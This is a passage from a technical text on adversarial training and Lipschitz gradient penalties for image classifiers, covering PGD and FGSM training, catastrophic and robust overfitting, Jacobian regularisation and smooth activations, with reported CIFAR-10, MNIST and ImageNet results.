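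## Theory of adversarial training: the worst point near each example

Noise injection averages the loss over all directions around an image, so the few harmful directions count for little. Adversarial training replaces the average with a maximum. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form,

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

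where δ is the perturbation. The inner problem is an attacker's: find the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The outer problem is to choose weights that keep this highest loss small on average. A small maximum is a guarantee for that image. With the cross-entropy loss, a maximum below log 2, or about 0.69, is enough, because the correct class then keeps more than half of the probability under every allowed perturbation. In practice, training only approximates the maximum, by a gradient search.

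### One training step

For the search, Mądry and colleagues use PGD, the many-step attack introduced in the previous section. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, each colour value may change by up to 8 steps of the 8-bit scale, so ε is 8/255 in the L∞ norm. The search starts by changing every value by a random amount between −8 and 8. It then computes the input gradient of the loss at the perturbed image and moves every value by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss. After seven such moves it stops. In symbols, with step size α, each move is

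$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big).$$

The clipping projects the perturbation back into the allowed set. For example, if the limit is 8, a change that has grown from +7 to +9 returns to +8. Implementations also clip the image itself to the valid range of pixel values. In the L2 version, each step follows the gradient rather than its signs, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

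The final perturbed image then replaces the original in an ordinary weight update. The update treats the perturbation as fixed, although a change in the weights would also change the worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this for a smooth loss and an exact maximiser by showing that the weight gradient at the worst point gives a direction that lowers the maximum. ReLU networks are not smooth and seven steps do not find the exact maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

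Each update takes eight gradient computations instead of one. The network also has a harder function to fit. A straight line may separate two sets of points but cut through the boxes of allowed perturbations around them, and a boundary that avoids all the boxes can be much more complicated. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every input to the same class, although the same networks classified accurately after ordinary training.

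### The first-order penalty

For small ε, the inner maximum has a simple formula. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss at the clean image. Then

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+\delta^\top g,$$

and the attacker has to make $\delta^\top g$ as large as possible. Under an L∞ limit, this is the earlier problem of the linear score, with $g$ in place of the weights. The best choice is the FGSM perturbation, and the gain is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its elements. In general, for a limit on the Lp norm, Hölder's inequality gives

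$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+\varepsilon\,\|g\|_{p^*},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1{p^*}=1.$$

The norm with index $p^*$ is the dual norm. The L2 norm is its own dual, so training against an L2 attack penalises the ordinary length of the gradient. The linear term is the penalty in adversarial training, whereas under noise injection it averages to zero and the penalty begins with terms of order σ².

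*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) obtains FGSM and its L1 penalty as a special case of this kind of formula, but objects that the L1 penalty is unnatural because it treats directions unequally. For a gradient of length 1 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the penalty is about 1.74 if all 3,072 elements are equally large, but 0.031 if a single element holds the whole gradient. L∞ training therefore penalises slopes spread over many pixels much more strongly than slopes concentrated in a few.

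#### An exact case

For logistic regression, the linear classifier with two classes, the FGSM perturbation is exactly the worst one. Let $m=y(w^\top x+b)$ be the margin, with label $y=\pm1$, so that the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. A perturbation within ε can lower the margin by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and FGSM does so. The worst loss is then

$$\log\!\left(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\right)$$

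for any ε, large or small. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten threes from sevens. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25.

The exact result puts the penalty inside the loss, whereas the first-order formula adds it outside, and the difference can be large. If the margin is 7 (99.9% confidence) and $\varepsilon\|w\|_1=10$, the first-order formula predicts a worst loss of only about 0.01, because the loss gradient is tiny when the classifier is so confident. The true worst loss is 3.05, since the attack lowers the margin to −3. Small noise and penalties on the loss gradient both have little effect on confident examples, but a search over a finite distance can still find the errors near them.

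Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that, because the penalty is inside the loss, it has almost no effect once the margin is far larger than $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, whereas ordinary L1 weight decay continues to shrink the weights. FGSM is the strongest attack only if the L∞ norm is the right measure of perturbation size. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) notes that FGSM changes pixels near the image border by the full ε although their weights are almost zero. Perturbing images along the actual gradient, scaled to a fixed L2 length, caused nearly the same error rate with less distortion.

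### Single-step training and its collapse

If the loss were linear throughout the allowed set, one FGSM step would be as good as seven PGD steps. FGSM training takes two gradient computations per update, compared with eight for PGD. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training works reasonably well at small ε. At large ε, the networks they trained this way fitted the FGSM examples but had no robustness against PGD.

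*Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a typical case in a residual network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. At around epoch 13 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD collapsed while accuracy under FGSM jumped, on both training and test images. Someone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would therefore mistake the collapse for an improvement. The same happened with a different single-step attack, so the problem is not limited to FGSM.

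According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), training changes the surface so that the gradient at the clean image no longer points towards the harmful inputs. This is gradient masking. An invented example shows how it can happen. Suppose that the loss at distance $t$ along the FGSM direction is

$$h(t)=2\sin^2(\pi t/\varepsilon)+0.1\,t/\varepsilon.$$

The slope at $t=0$ is positive, so FGSM moves to $t=\varepsilon$, where the loss is only 0.1. The loss peaks at 2.05 halfway there, and a search with steps of $\varepsilon/4$ reaches that peak after two steps. FGSM from the clean image always changes every element with a nonzero gradient by exactly $\varepsilon$, so the training loss does not depend on the loss between the clean image and the FGSM point.

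*Fast is better than free* found that FGSM training can still produce robust networks if the search starts from a random perturbation and the step is not too large. With a random start, training also visits points inside the allowed set. The paper recommends measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopping training when it collapses. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists later remedies. GradAlign encourages the gradients at the clean and perturbed images to agree. Another method uses stronger starting noise and omits the projection, and others learn the starting perturbation or reuse information from earlier epochs. The same paper says these methods do not adequately explain the collapse. In June 2026, *SORA* (2026) still used plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether other methods overcome the collapse.

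### Adversarial training as a limit on the Jacobian

The dual-norm formula concerns the gradient of one number, the loss. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, extend the idea to all the scores at once. For a small perturbation, the change in the scores is $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. The quantity

$$\|J\|_{p,q}=\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|Jv\|_q$$

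is the largest change in the scores, measured in the Lq norm, per unit of input change in the Lp norm. When $p$ and $q$ are both 2, it is the Jacobian's largest stretching factor. When both are infinite, it is the largest L1 norm of any single score's gradient, the counterpart of the L1 penalty above.

The power method is the standard way to compute the largest stretching factor. It starts from a random input direction $v$, computes the resulting change in the scores, $u=Jv$, and maps this back to the input as $J^\top u$. The result, rescaled to length 1, becomes the new $v$. Repeating these steps turns $v$ towards the direction that $J$ stretches most. A PGD step has the same structure. A forward pass gives the scores, the loss determines a direction $u$ in score space, and backpropagation multiplies $u$ by $J^\top$.

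Roth and colleagues prove that adversarial training is equivalent to a penalty on $\|J\|_{p,q}$ under three conditions. The allowed perturbations must all lie within one linear piece of a ReLU network. The attack must maximise the Lq distance between the clean and the perturbed scores. The step size must go to infinity, so that each step depends only on the latest gradient. Ordinary adversarial training meets none of these conditions exactly. With the cross-entropy loss, for instance, $u$ is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, which may not be the direction in which the scores can change most.

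The linearity condition is less restrictive than it looks, because the Jacobian only has to stay roughly constant. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks remained almost linear around the data out to about the ε used in training, and were much closer to linear than ordinary networks. The theorem therefore describes a network more accurately after adversarial training has smoothed it than at the start of training.

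They also trained networks with the Jacobian penalty directly, choosing its strength to match the clean accuracy of adversarial training. Both methods strongly reduced the Jacobian's stretching factors on test images, and the resulting networks were about equally robust under a ten-step attack. Penalising the product of the layers' stretching factors, which bounds the steepness everywhere, had almost no effect on either measure. Adversarial training enlarged the linear pieces around test images but not around random points in the input space, so it acts locally and may leave the surface steep where there are no data.

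According to the theory, one reason a single gradient step is weak is that it corresponds to one round of the power method, which usually needs several. This applies only with more than two classes. With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters, and its gradient already gives the worst direction. The theory does not explain catastrophic overfitting, where the surface bends sharply inside the allowed set, a case the theorem excludes.

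Roth and colleagues also expect the Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$, which small noise penalises, to work less well than the largest stretching factor. With ten classes, however, the Jacobian has only ten rows, so the Frobenius norm is at most $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times the largest stretching factor. The choice of norm therefore cannot account for the factor of about 55 between random and worst-case directions on CIFAR-10, which comes from how the perturbation is chosen.

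### What the search leaves unprotected

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that an approximate inner search returns a lower bound on the true worst loss, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound. A small lower bound does not prove that the network is robust, because the search may have missed a harmful perturbation. The network may still be robust, but proving it would require a small upper bound.

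To see how much their search might be missing, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five example images. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers, although the end points were far apart and lay in nearly perpendicular directions. They conjecture that no attack based only on gradients will find much higher losses than PGD, which would make robustness to PGD a good indication of robustness to all such attacks. They acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist.

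Random restarts are weak evidence against such maxima in high dimensions. A region that covers half of the allowed range of every colour value fills only about one part in $10^{925}$ of the allowed set, so the search will find it only if gradients elsewhere lead there. A gradient search can also stop at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still rises in some directions. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) proposes an extra push along the direction of greatest curvature to escape such points.

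Even a perfect search would cover only perturbations within the chosen norm and ε. An L∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows some perturbations with an L2 length of 1.74, but it allows all perturbations only up to an L2 length of 0.031, because a longer one could put its whole change into a single colour value. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained at ε = 0.3, became much less robust soon after attacks exceeded that size, but it kept good accuracy under L2 attacks of length 4.5. A perturbation of that length changes each pixel by 0.16 if spread evenly over all 784, which is within the training limit, but it could instead change 20 pixels from black to white, which is far outside it. The L2 result therefore suggests some protection beyond the perturbations allowed in training, though PGD may not have found the worst ones.

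Training with a very large ε does not avoid this. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier can then recover the label.

#### Robust overfitting

The objective also covers only the area around each training image. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that prolonged training can keep lowering the adversarial loss there while robustness on new images declines, which they call robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The table lists the robust accuracies they reported. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10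 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Norm and ε | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| SVHN | L2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | L2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet | L2, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

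The best values are slightly optimistic because they come from choosing the best epoch on the test images. But most of the declines are far too large for this to explain, especially on ImageNet.

In catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to resist a weak attack, but a stronger attack succeeds even on the training images. In robust overfitting, the network gets steadily better at resisting the strong attack on the training images, but this resistance does not carry over to new images. Ford and colleagues found a similar gap between training and test images with noise training.

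The most effective simple remedy was to stop training early. Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties and two forms of data augmentation, but none did better. Smoother learning-rate schedules and different network sizes did not remove the effect. Adding unlabelled images sometimes gave better results, but test performance then fluctuated strongly from epoch to epoch. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the reported robustness of newer methods such as TRADES, which explicitly balances clean and robust errors. Comparisons between defences can therefore depend heavily on when each training run stopped.

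### Stopping at the decision boundary

With a large ε, the search may carry an image far beyond the decision boundary, and training then demands the original label there. Woods and colleagues compare two L2 procedures, both with seven steps. The ordinary version follows the loss gradient, with each step of length ε/7. The other, which they call L2,min, looks for a point near the boundary. Before each step, it checks the network's answer. If the answer is correct, the step follows the loss gradient. If it is wrong, the step goes back towards the original image. The step lengths are

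$$\frac{2(7-n)}{7\cdot8}\,\varepsilon,\qquad n=0,1,\dots,6,$$

so they shrink from ε/4 to ε/28 and add up to ε.

Suppose ε is an RMSE of 0.1, which is an L2 length of about 5.5 on CIFAR-10, and the boundary is 0.5 away from the image in the direction of the gradient. L2,min moves to distances of 1.39, 0.20, 1.19, 0.40, 0.99, 0.59 and finally 0.40 from the image, so it trains on a point just inside the boundary. If the direction of the gradient stayed the same, the ordinary version would end at 5.5, eleven times as far away as the boundary.

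The drawback is that the current boundary determines how far the search goes. Suppose a lone example of class A lies at position 0 on a line, with examples of class B at −1 and 1. If the boundary lies at ±0.2, the search from A stops around there, while the searches from the two B examples can cover most of the remaining distance. Training then supports the label A only in a narrow region. If the boundary moves closer to A, the next search from A is shorter, and the network can eventually label the whole region B. The ordinary version would continue to train the network to predict A at greater distances.

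Woods and colleagues suggest that this is probably why L2,min at ε = 0.1 reduced clean accuracy to 73.8%. Their remedy is half-and-half training, in which unmodified images make up half of every batch. The lone example itself then always contributes to the loss with its correct label, wherever the boundary is. This raised clean accuracy to 84.4% without reducing the accuracy-robustness area. The recovery fits their explanation but does not establish it, since training on clean images could raise clean accuracy even if no example had been overrun by its neighbours.

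## Theory of Lipschitz penalties: small gradients at the training points

Noise injection and adversarial training both change the inputs on which the network trains. A Lipschitz penalty leaves the inputs as they are and adds a measure of the surface's steepness to the loss. The most common version uses the Jacobian of the scores at each training example:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+c\,\|J(x)\|_F^2,$$

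where $c$ sets the strength. The Jacobian's largest stretching factor is never greater than $\|J\|_F$. If the penalty is small, a very small step in any direction, including the worst one, barely changes the scores.

In a network with a single linear layer, $J$ is the weight matrix and the penalty is ordinary weight decay, but in deeper networks the two differ. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with each penalty. The norm $\|J\|_F$ was 32.9 without regularisation, 4.6 with weight decay and 1.1 with the Jacobian penalty, and clean accuracy was about 99% in all three cases.

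Woods and colleagues tested whether the slope at an image is a useful guide to what an attack can do, using an ordinary ImageNet network. The derivatives of a score had an average absolute value of 0.051, and successful attacks changed each of the 150,528 input elements by about 0.0033. Assuming a linear surface, a rough calculation from these figures limits the combined change in the scores of the true and target classes to at most about 50.7. The measured change averaged 26.1, about half that limit, so the slope was a usable but imprecise guide to the size of the effect.

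### Why the full Jacobian is expensive

Reducing a penalty on derivatives by gradient descent requires computing how those derivatives change with each weight. The standard method is double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun introduced in the early 1990s. A first backward pass through the network computes the gradient of a single number with respect to the input. The software records the steps of that pass, and a second backward pass differentiates the penalty with respect to the weights. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) notes that this never requires the full matrix of second derivatives, so the method takes little compute for a single number.

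The Jacobian has one row for each score, and each backward pass computes only one row. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) writes the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm as a sum of penalties, one per score, and concludes that computing time grows in proportion to the number of scores. Its algorithm saves up to a third of the time for activations such as ReLU, but the time still grows in proportion to the number of scores. The full Jacobian takes 10 extra gradient computations per image on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. Woods and colleagues trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images for 65 epochs, so the full Jacobian would have added about 83 billion gradient computations.

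Penalising the gradient of the summed scores takes a single pass, but the scores' gradients can cancel in the sum. If two scores have gradients $g$ and $-g$, their sum has a gradient of zero, while their difference, which decides the class, has a gradient of $2g$. *ROAD* (2026) describes this failure in a critic network with many outputs and penalises the whole Jacobian instead, using random vectors to estimate it.

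### Sampling the outputs

For each training image, Woods and colleagues draw $K$ of the $V$ outputs at random, without replacement, and penalise only the derivatives of those outputs:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\frac{\psi}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial f_{v_k}}{\partial x_j}\right|^{z}.$$

Here $v_1,\dots,v_K$ are the drawn outputs, $N$ is the number of input elements, ψ is the strength and $z$ is a power, normally 2. The outputs are the scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

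With $z=2$, the inner sum is the squared length of one row of the Jacobian. Each row has a probability of $K/V$ of appearing in the draw, so on average the double sum equals $K/V$ times the total over all rows, which is $\|J\|_F^2$. The number of draws then cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[L_{\text{adv}}]=\frac{\psi}{KN}\cdot\frac{K}{V}\,\|J\|_F^2=\frac{\psi}{VN}\,\|J\|_F^2.$$

On CIFAR-10, with $V=10$ and $N=3{,}072$, a strength of ψ = 220 gives $\|J\|_F^2$ a coefficient of about 0.0072. Even with a single draw, the average weight update is the same as under the full penalty. A larger $K$ only reduces the scatter of individual updates around that average.

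Woods and colleagues compared $K$ = 1, 2, 4 and 8 draws on CIFAR-10 at ψ = 220. Clean accuracy stayed between 84.5% and 85.0% and the accuracy-robustness area between 0.0082 and 0.0084, so they used a single draw afterwards. This is a mild test because CIFAR-10 has only ten outputs, and each comes up about 20 times per image in 200 epochs. In 65 epochs on ImageNet, at least 935 of the 1,000 outputs never come up for a given image. The method then depends on the outputs and images sharing most of their weights, so that flattening one output at one image also helps at other outputs and images. This is plausible, but the CIFAR-10 comparison cannot confirm it.

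#### Random projections

Hoffman and colleagues sample differently. They draw a random direction $u$ of length 1 in the space of scores and compute the input gradient of the single number $u\cdot f$. Averaged over all directions, each $u_i^2$ is $1/V$ and the products of different elements vanish, so

$$\|J\|_F^2=V\,\mathbb{E}_u\,\|J^\top u\|^2.$$

(One of their printed formulas omits the factor $V$, but their algorithm includes it.) Drawing a single output means choosing $u$ along one of the coordinate axes. Both methods have the same average, but their scatter can differ greatly. Suppose one of 1,000 scores is steep and the rest are flat. Drawing one output misses the steep score 999 times in 1,000 and overestimates the squared norm by a factor of 1,000 the other time. A random direction almost always has some component along the steep score, and the standard deviation of its estimate is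 only about 1.4 times the true value. If all the rows have the same length, drawing one output is better because it gives the exact value every time.

Random projections are therefore safer when there are many outputs. In Hoffman and colleagues' MNIST experiments, a single projection per image, with 100 images per batch, gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact computation. With the penalty, training took about 1.3 times as long, and about twice as long for a larger network on CIFAR-10. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) uses similar products with random vectors to penalise the length of the Jacobian's longest row. It reports that the extra time is negligible when the penalty is computed only once every few updates.

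### Penalising the gradient of the loss

The loss is a single number, so its input gradient takes one backward pass however many classes there are. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, penalise the square of this gradient's norm. They obtain the squared norm from a variant of adversarial training in which the attacker may go any distance but pays a cost of $\|\delta\|^2/(2\rho)$ for a perturbation δ. If the loss is linear with gradient $g$, the best perturbation in the L2 norm has length $\rho\|g\|$, and after subtracting the cost the attacker gains

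$$\frac{\rho}{2}\,\|g\|^2.$$

A fixed limit ε gives the penalty $\varepsilon\|g\|$ from the previous section instead. During training, a squared penalty pushes the gradient towards zero less strongly as the gradient shrinks, whereas the unsquared norm pushes with constant strength. Finlay and Oberman also prove an upper bound for curved surfaces, but it requires the loss and network to be twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU networks.

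As in the logistic-regression example in the previous section, the loss gradient is tiny wherever the network is confident, even if its scores change steeply with the input. The Jacobian penalty does not weaken as the network becomes more confident.

Finlay and Oberman avoid double backpropagation by measuring the slope over a short distance $h$:

$$\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_2^2\approx\left(\frac{\ell(x+hs)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2,\qquad s=\frac{\nabla\ell(x)}{\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_2}.$$

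An ordinary backward pass gives the direction $s$, which training then treats as fixed. A second ordinary backward pass differentiates the right-hand side with respect to the weights. On CIFAR-10 networks, this method was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet trained in about 33 hours on four graphics cards with the penalty, compared with 20 hours without it.

The finite step also lets the method penalise steep slopes near the training example, which an exact derivative at the example misses. Suppose the loss rises with slope 0.1 from the example and with slope 1,000.1 beyond a distance of 0.005. The exact squared gradient at the example is 0.01. With $h=0.01$, the value used by Finlay and Oberman, the finite difference is about 500 and its square about 250,000. The approximation is very inaccurate here, but the inaccuracy is useful. However, the step goes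 only in the direction of the gradient, and if the gradient is exactly zero, the method sets $s$ to zero and the penalty vanishes.

### Searching for the steepest pair of points

*CLIP* (Bungert, Raab and colleagues, 2021) targets the Lipschitz constant itself. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large networks. The product of the layers' constants is easy to compute but can overestimate the network's constant, even for tiny networks. For example, the absolute value $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but each of its two weight layers has a constant of $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2.

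CLIP keeps a set of pairs of inputs and adds the steepest slope between any pair to the loss:

$$\lambda\,\max_{(x,x')}\frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

Before each weight update, gradient ascent moves the two points of every pair to increase the slope between them. The strength λ rises while training accuracy is above a chosen target and falls while it is below. The points need no labels and can move away from the training examples, so the search can find steep regions that a penalty at the examples would miss. Like the search in adversarial training, it gives only a lower bound on the maximum, because a steeper pair may exist elsewhere.

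Bungert and colleagues prove a result for the ideal objective, which uses the true Lipschitz constant instead of the search. If the network can fit the data perfectly and the optimal weights converge as λ goes to zero, the limit is a function that fits the data with the smallest possible Lipschitz constant. For the two training points in the first section, that function is the straight line between them, so the oscillating alternatives are no longer optimal. As λ goes to infinity, the network approaches a constant function.

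They also fitted a function of one variable from 100 noisy samples, with two wide gaps in the data. The ordinary network oscillated strongly. CLIP at moderate strength removed the oscillations, but at λ = 10 it made the network too smooth to fit the function well. This is direct evidence that, in one dimension, the penalty controls the fitted function between the training points. In 3,072 dimensions, a limited set of pairs can miss a steep region much more easily.

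### A cliff beside a flat point

The Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient anywhere in the input space, so Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) warn in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* that the largest gradient over the training data can be a "gross underestimate" of it. A penalty that averages squared gradients over the training data is even further from the Lipschitz constant, because a few very steep places may hardly change the average.

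Consider a training example at $x=0$ and the function

$$f(x)=k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.01).$$

Suppose a training example lies at $x=0$, and $f(x)$ is zero up to $x=0.01$ and rises with slope $k$ from there. The gradient at the example is zero for every $k$, so an exact gradient penalty there is also zero. If the margin of the correct class is $1-f(x)$ and $k=1{,}000$, the class changes at $x=0.011$ and the Lipschitz constant is 1,000. Raising $k$ to a million would move the boundary slightly closer to the example without changing the penalty.

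The same can happen in any ReLU network, because the penalty at a training example controls only the slope of the linear piece that contains the example and sets no minimum size for that piece. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) considers a convex loss with a limit on the Jacobian and the offset at each training example. It proves that, for sufficiently sparse data, the best classifier varies only along the direction of the example itself and has the greatest possible local robustness. But the paper defines local robustness by extending the linear function at the example over the whole input space, so the theorem does not rule out a steep change at the edge of the piece.

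There is some reason to expect training to produce cliffs. The scores have to change by a certain amount between two examples of different classes, and a penalty at the examples is the same whether that change is gradual or abrupt. Woods and colleagues similarly describe the intended effect as the penalty making each training example a stable point while the classification loss forces the necessary changes to happen between examples. Where those changes happen, and how abruptly, depends on the architecture and the rest of the training procedure.

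Finlay and Oberman give a condition that includes the missing quantity. Let $\ell$ be the highest wrong score minus the correct score, so that the answer is correct while $\ell$ is negative. Let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which $\ell$ can exceed its linear estimate within a distance of ε. No perturbation up to size ε changes the answer if

$$-\ell(x)-\omega(\varepsilon)\ge\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*,$$

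where the star denotes the dual norm. The classification loss makes the first term large, and the gradient penalty makes the right-hand side small. Neither acts directly on ω. In the cliff example, ω is zero up to ε = 0.01 and reaches 10 at ε = 0.02, far more than the margin of 1.

Finlay and Oberman found that networks trained with their penalty and adversarially trained networks both had a much smaller estimated ω than ordinary networks. This suggests that typical cliffs are less severe than the one in the example. However, they estimated ω by extrapolating statistically from samples, and they acknowledge that the resulting bound fails on some images. A guarantee requires an upper bound on the slope everywhere. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, build such a bound into the training of networks with one hidden layer.

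### Why the activation function should be smooth

ReLU also makes a gradient penalty harder to minimise. A hidden unit that contributes $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$ has slope $aw$ when it is on and zero when it is off. The bias $b$ determines where the kink lies but does not affect either slope. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* finds that a gradient penalty in a ReLU network therefore sends no gradient to the biases. The penalty can shrink an active unit's weights, but it can't move a nearby kink by changing the bias.

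If the 0.01 in the cliff example is made adjustable, the penalty at $x=0$ is zero while the kink lies to the right and jumps to $k^2$ when the kink passes to the left. Its derivative with respect to the kink's position is zero on both sides of the jump. Etmann shows that ReLU networks have such discontinuities in general, and argues that averaging over a batch makes them less of a problem in practice. Averaging smooths out individual jumps, but it gives the biases no gradient where every example contributes zero.

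Woods and colleagues replace ReLU with a function they call the Half-Huber ReLU:

$$h(x)=\begin{cases}0,&x<0,\\ d\,x^2,&0\le x<\frac{1}{2d},\\ x-\frac{1}{4d},&x\ge\frac{1}{2d}.\end{cases}$$

The number $d$ determines how quickly the slope rises. They use $d=1$, so the slope grows steadily from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5. At an input of 0.2, the slope is 0.4, and the derivative of the squared slope with respect to the bias is 1.6. That derivative is zero with ReLU, but here the penalty can shift the bias as well as shrink the weights.

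With ψ = 12,000 on CIFAR-10, the Half-Huber ReLU raised clean accuracy from 56.5% to 78.0% and the accuracy-robustness area from 0.0110 to 0.0125. It also gave a larger area than a more weakly penalised ReLU network with about the same clean accuracy. Woods and colleagues suggest that their attack may have had more trouble following the ReLU network's gradients. If so, the measurements overstate that network's robustness and therefore understate the advantage of the smooth activation.

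A smooth activation does not by itself remove cliffs. In the example with $k=1{,}000$, the Half-Huber ReLU lowers the output at $x=0.02$ from 10 to 0.1. But if the factor of 1,000 comes before the activation instead of after it, the output is 9.75, almost as high as before. The Half-Huber ReLU is also exactly flat for negative inputs, unlike GELU, a smooth activation common in newer networks, so the penalty at the training example remains zero in both versions.

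### Adding noise or adversarial examples to the penalty

Training can detect a cliff only by evaluating the network somewhere beyond it, so Woods and colleagues combine the penalty with noise or adversarial training. In the cliff example, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 lands beyond $x=0.01$ in about 46% of draws, and the high loss there leads training to lower the cliff. This also works in 3,072 dimensions if the cliff extends across the whole space perpendicular to one direction, because the noise along that direction still has a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise is much less useful against a narrow spike or a boundary five standard deviations away.

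Adversarial training can find narrower cliffs, but its search needs a gradient to follow. If the gradient at the clean image is zero, a search that starts there does not move. With a random start within 8/255, about a third of searches in the one-dimensional example would begin beyond the cliff. The searches of Woods and colleagues also take steps of a fixed length, so even a tiny gradient is enough if it points in the right direction. This matters more with a gradient penalty, because the penalty shrinks the gradients at the training images.

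Gradient masking can also distort tests of the finished network. Finlay and Oberman note that it made several earlier defences based on small gradients appear robust, so they included attacks that do not use gradients in their own tests. Woods and colleagues say that adding noise or adversarial examples does not guarantee that training corrects a cliff, but that both reduced the problem somewhat in their experiments. They add that data augmentation and batch normalisation already supply some noise. Batch normalisation does so because it rescales values inside the network by amounts that depend on the other images in the batch.

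### How close the penalty is to small noise

For squared error, Bishop's result gives small noise the penalty $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|J\|_F^2$. The stochastic Lipschitz penalty has the same form on average, and the coefficients agree when

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{2\psi}{VN}}.$$

On CIFAR-10, with colour values between 0 and 1, ψ = 4 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.016, ψ = 220 to σ ≈ 0.12 and ψ = 12,000 to σ ≈ 0.88. To leading order, small noise therefore provides any information about the worst direction that the penalty provides.

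With cross-entropy the two differ even for small noise. Let $g_i$ be the input gradient of score $i$, $p_i$ the predicted probability of class $i$, and $\bar g=\sum_i p_i g_i$ the average gradient. The two-class penalty from the section on noise then generalises to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i p_i\,\|g_i-\bar g\|^2.$$

Only differences between the scores' gradients matter, and as before they matter little on confident examples. The Jacobian penalty, by contrast, gives every score equal weight at any level of confidence. It also penalises changes that raise all the scores equally, although these cannot change the class. To avoid this, Woods and colleagues tried a variant that sometimes penalises the gradient of the difference between the correct score and the highest wrong one.

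Finlay and Oberman cite Bishop for the claim that adding noise is equivalent to penalising the squared length of the loss gradient. For an image with label $i$, the loss gradient is $\bar g-g_i$. If labels occur as often as the network predicts, the average of its squared length is exactly the sum above, so the claim holds for cross-entropy. The claim fails if the network is overconfident. With two classes, 99.9% confidence and no errors on the training images, noise gives the squared gradient of the score difference a weight of about 0.001, while the penalty on the loss gradient gives it a weight of only about 0.000001.

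The largest practical difference is that strengthening the penalty through noise also moves the training inputs further from the examples. To match ψ = 12,000, the noise would have to be so strong that the images were barely recognisable, and the small-noise formula would no longer apply. The explicit penalty can be this strong while the network still trains on clear images, but it lacks the one advantage of larger noise, which is that training evaluates the network away from the examples. Noise also adds random variation to each update, because the linear effect of a noise vector on the loss averages to zero only over many draws.

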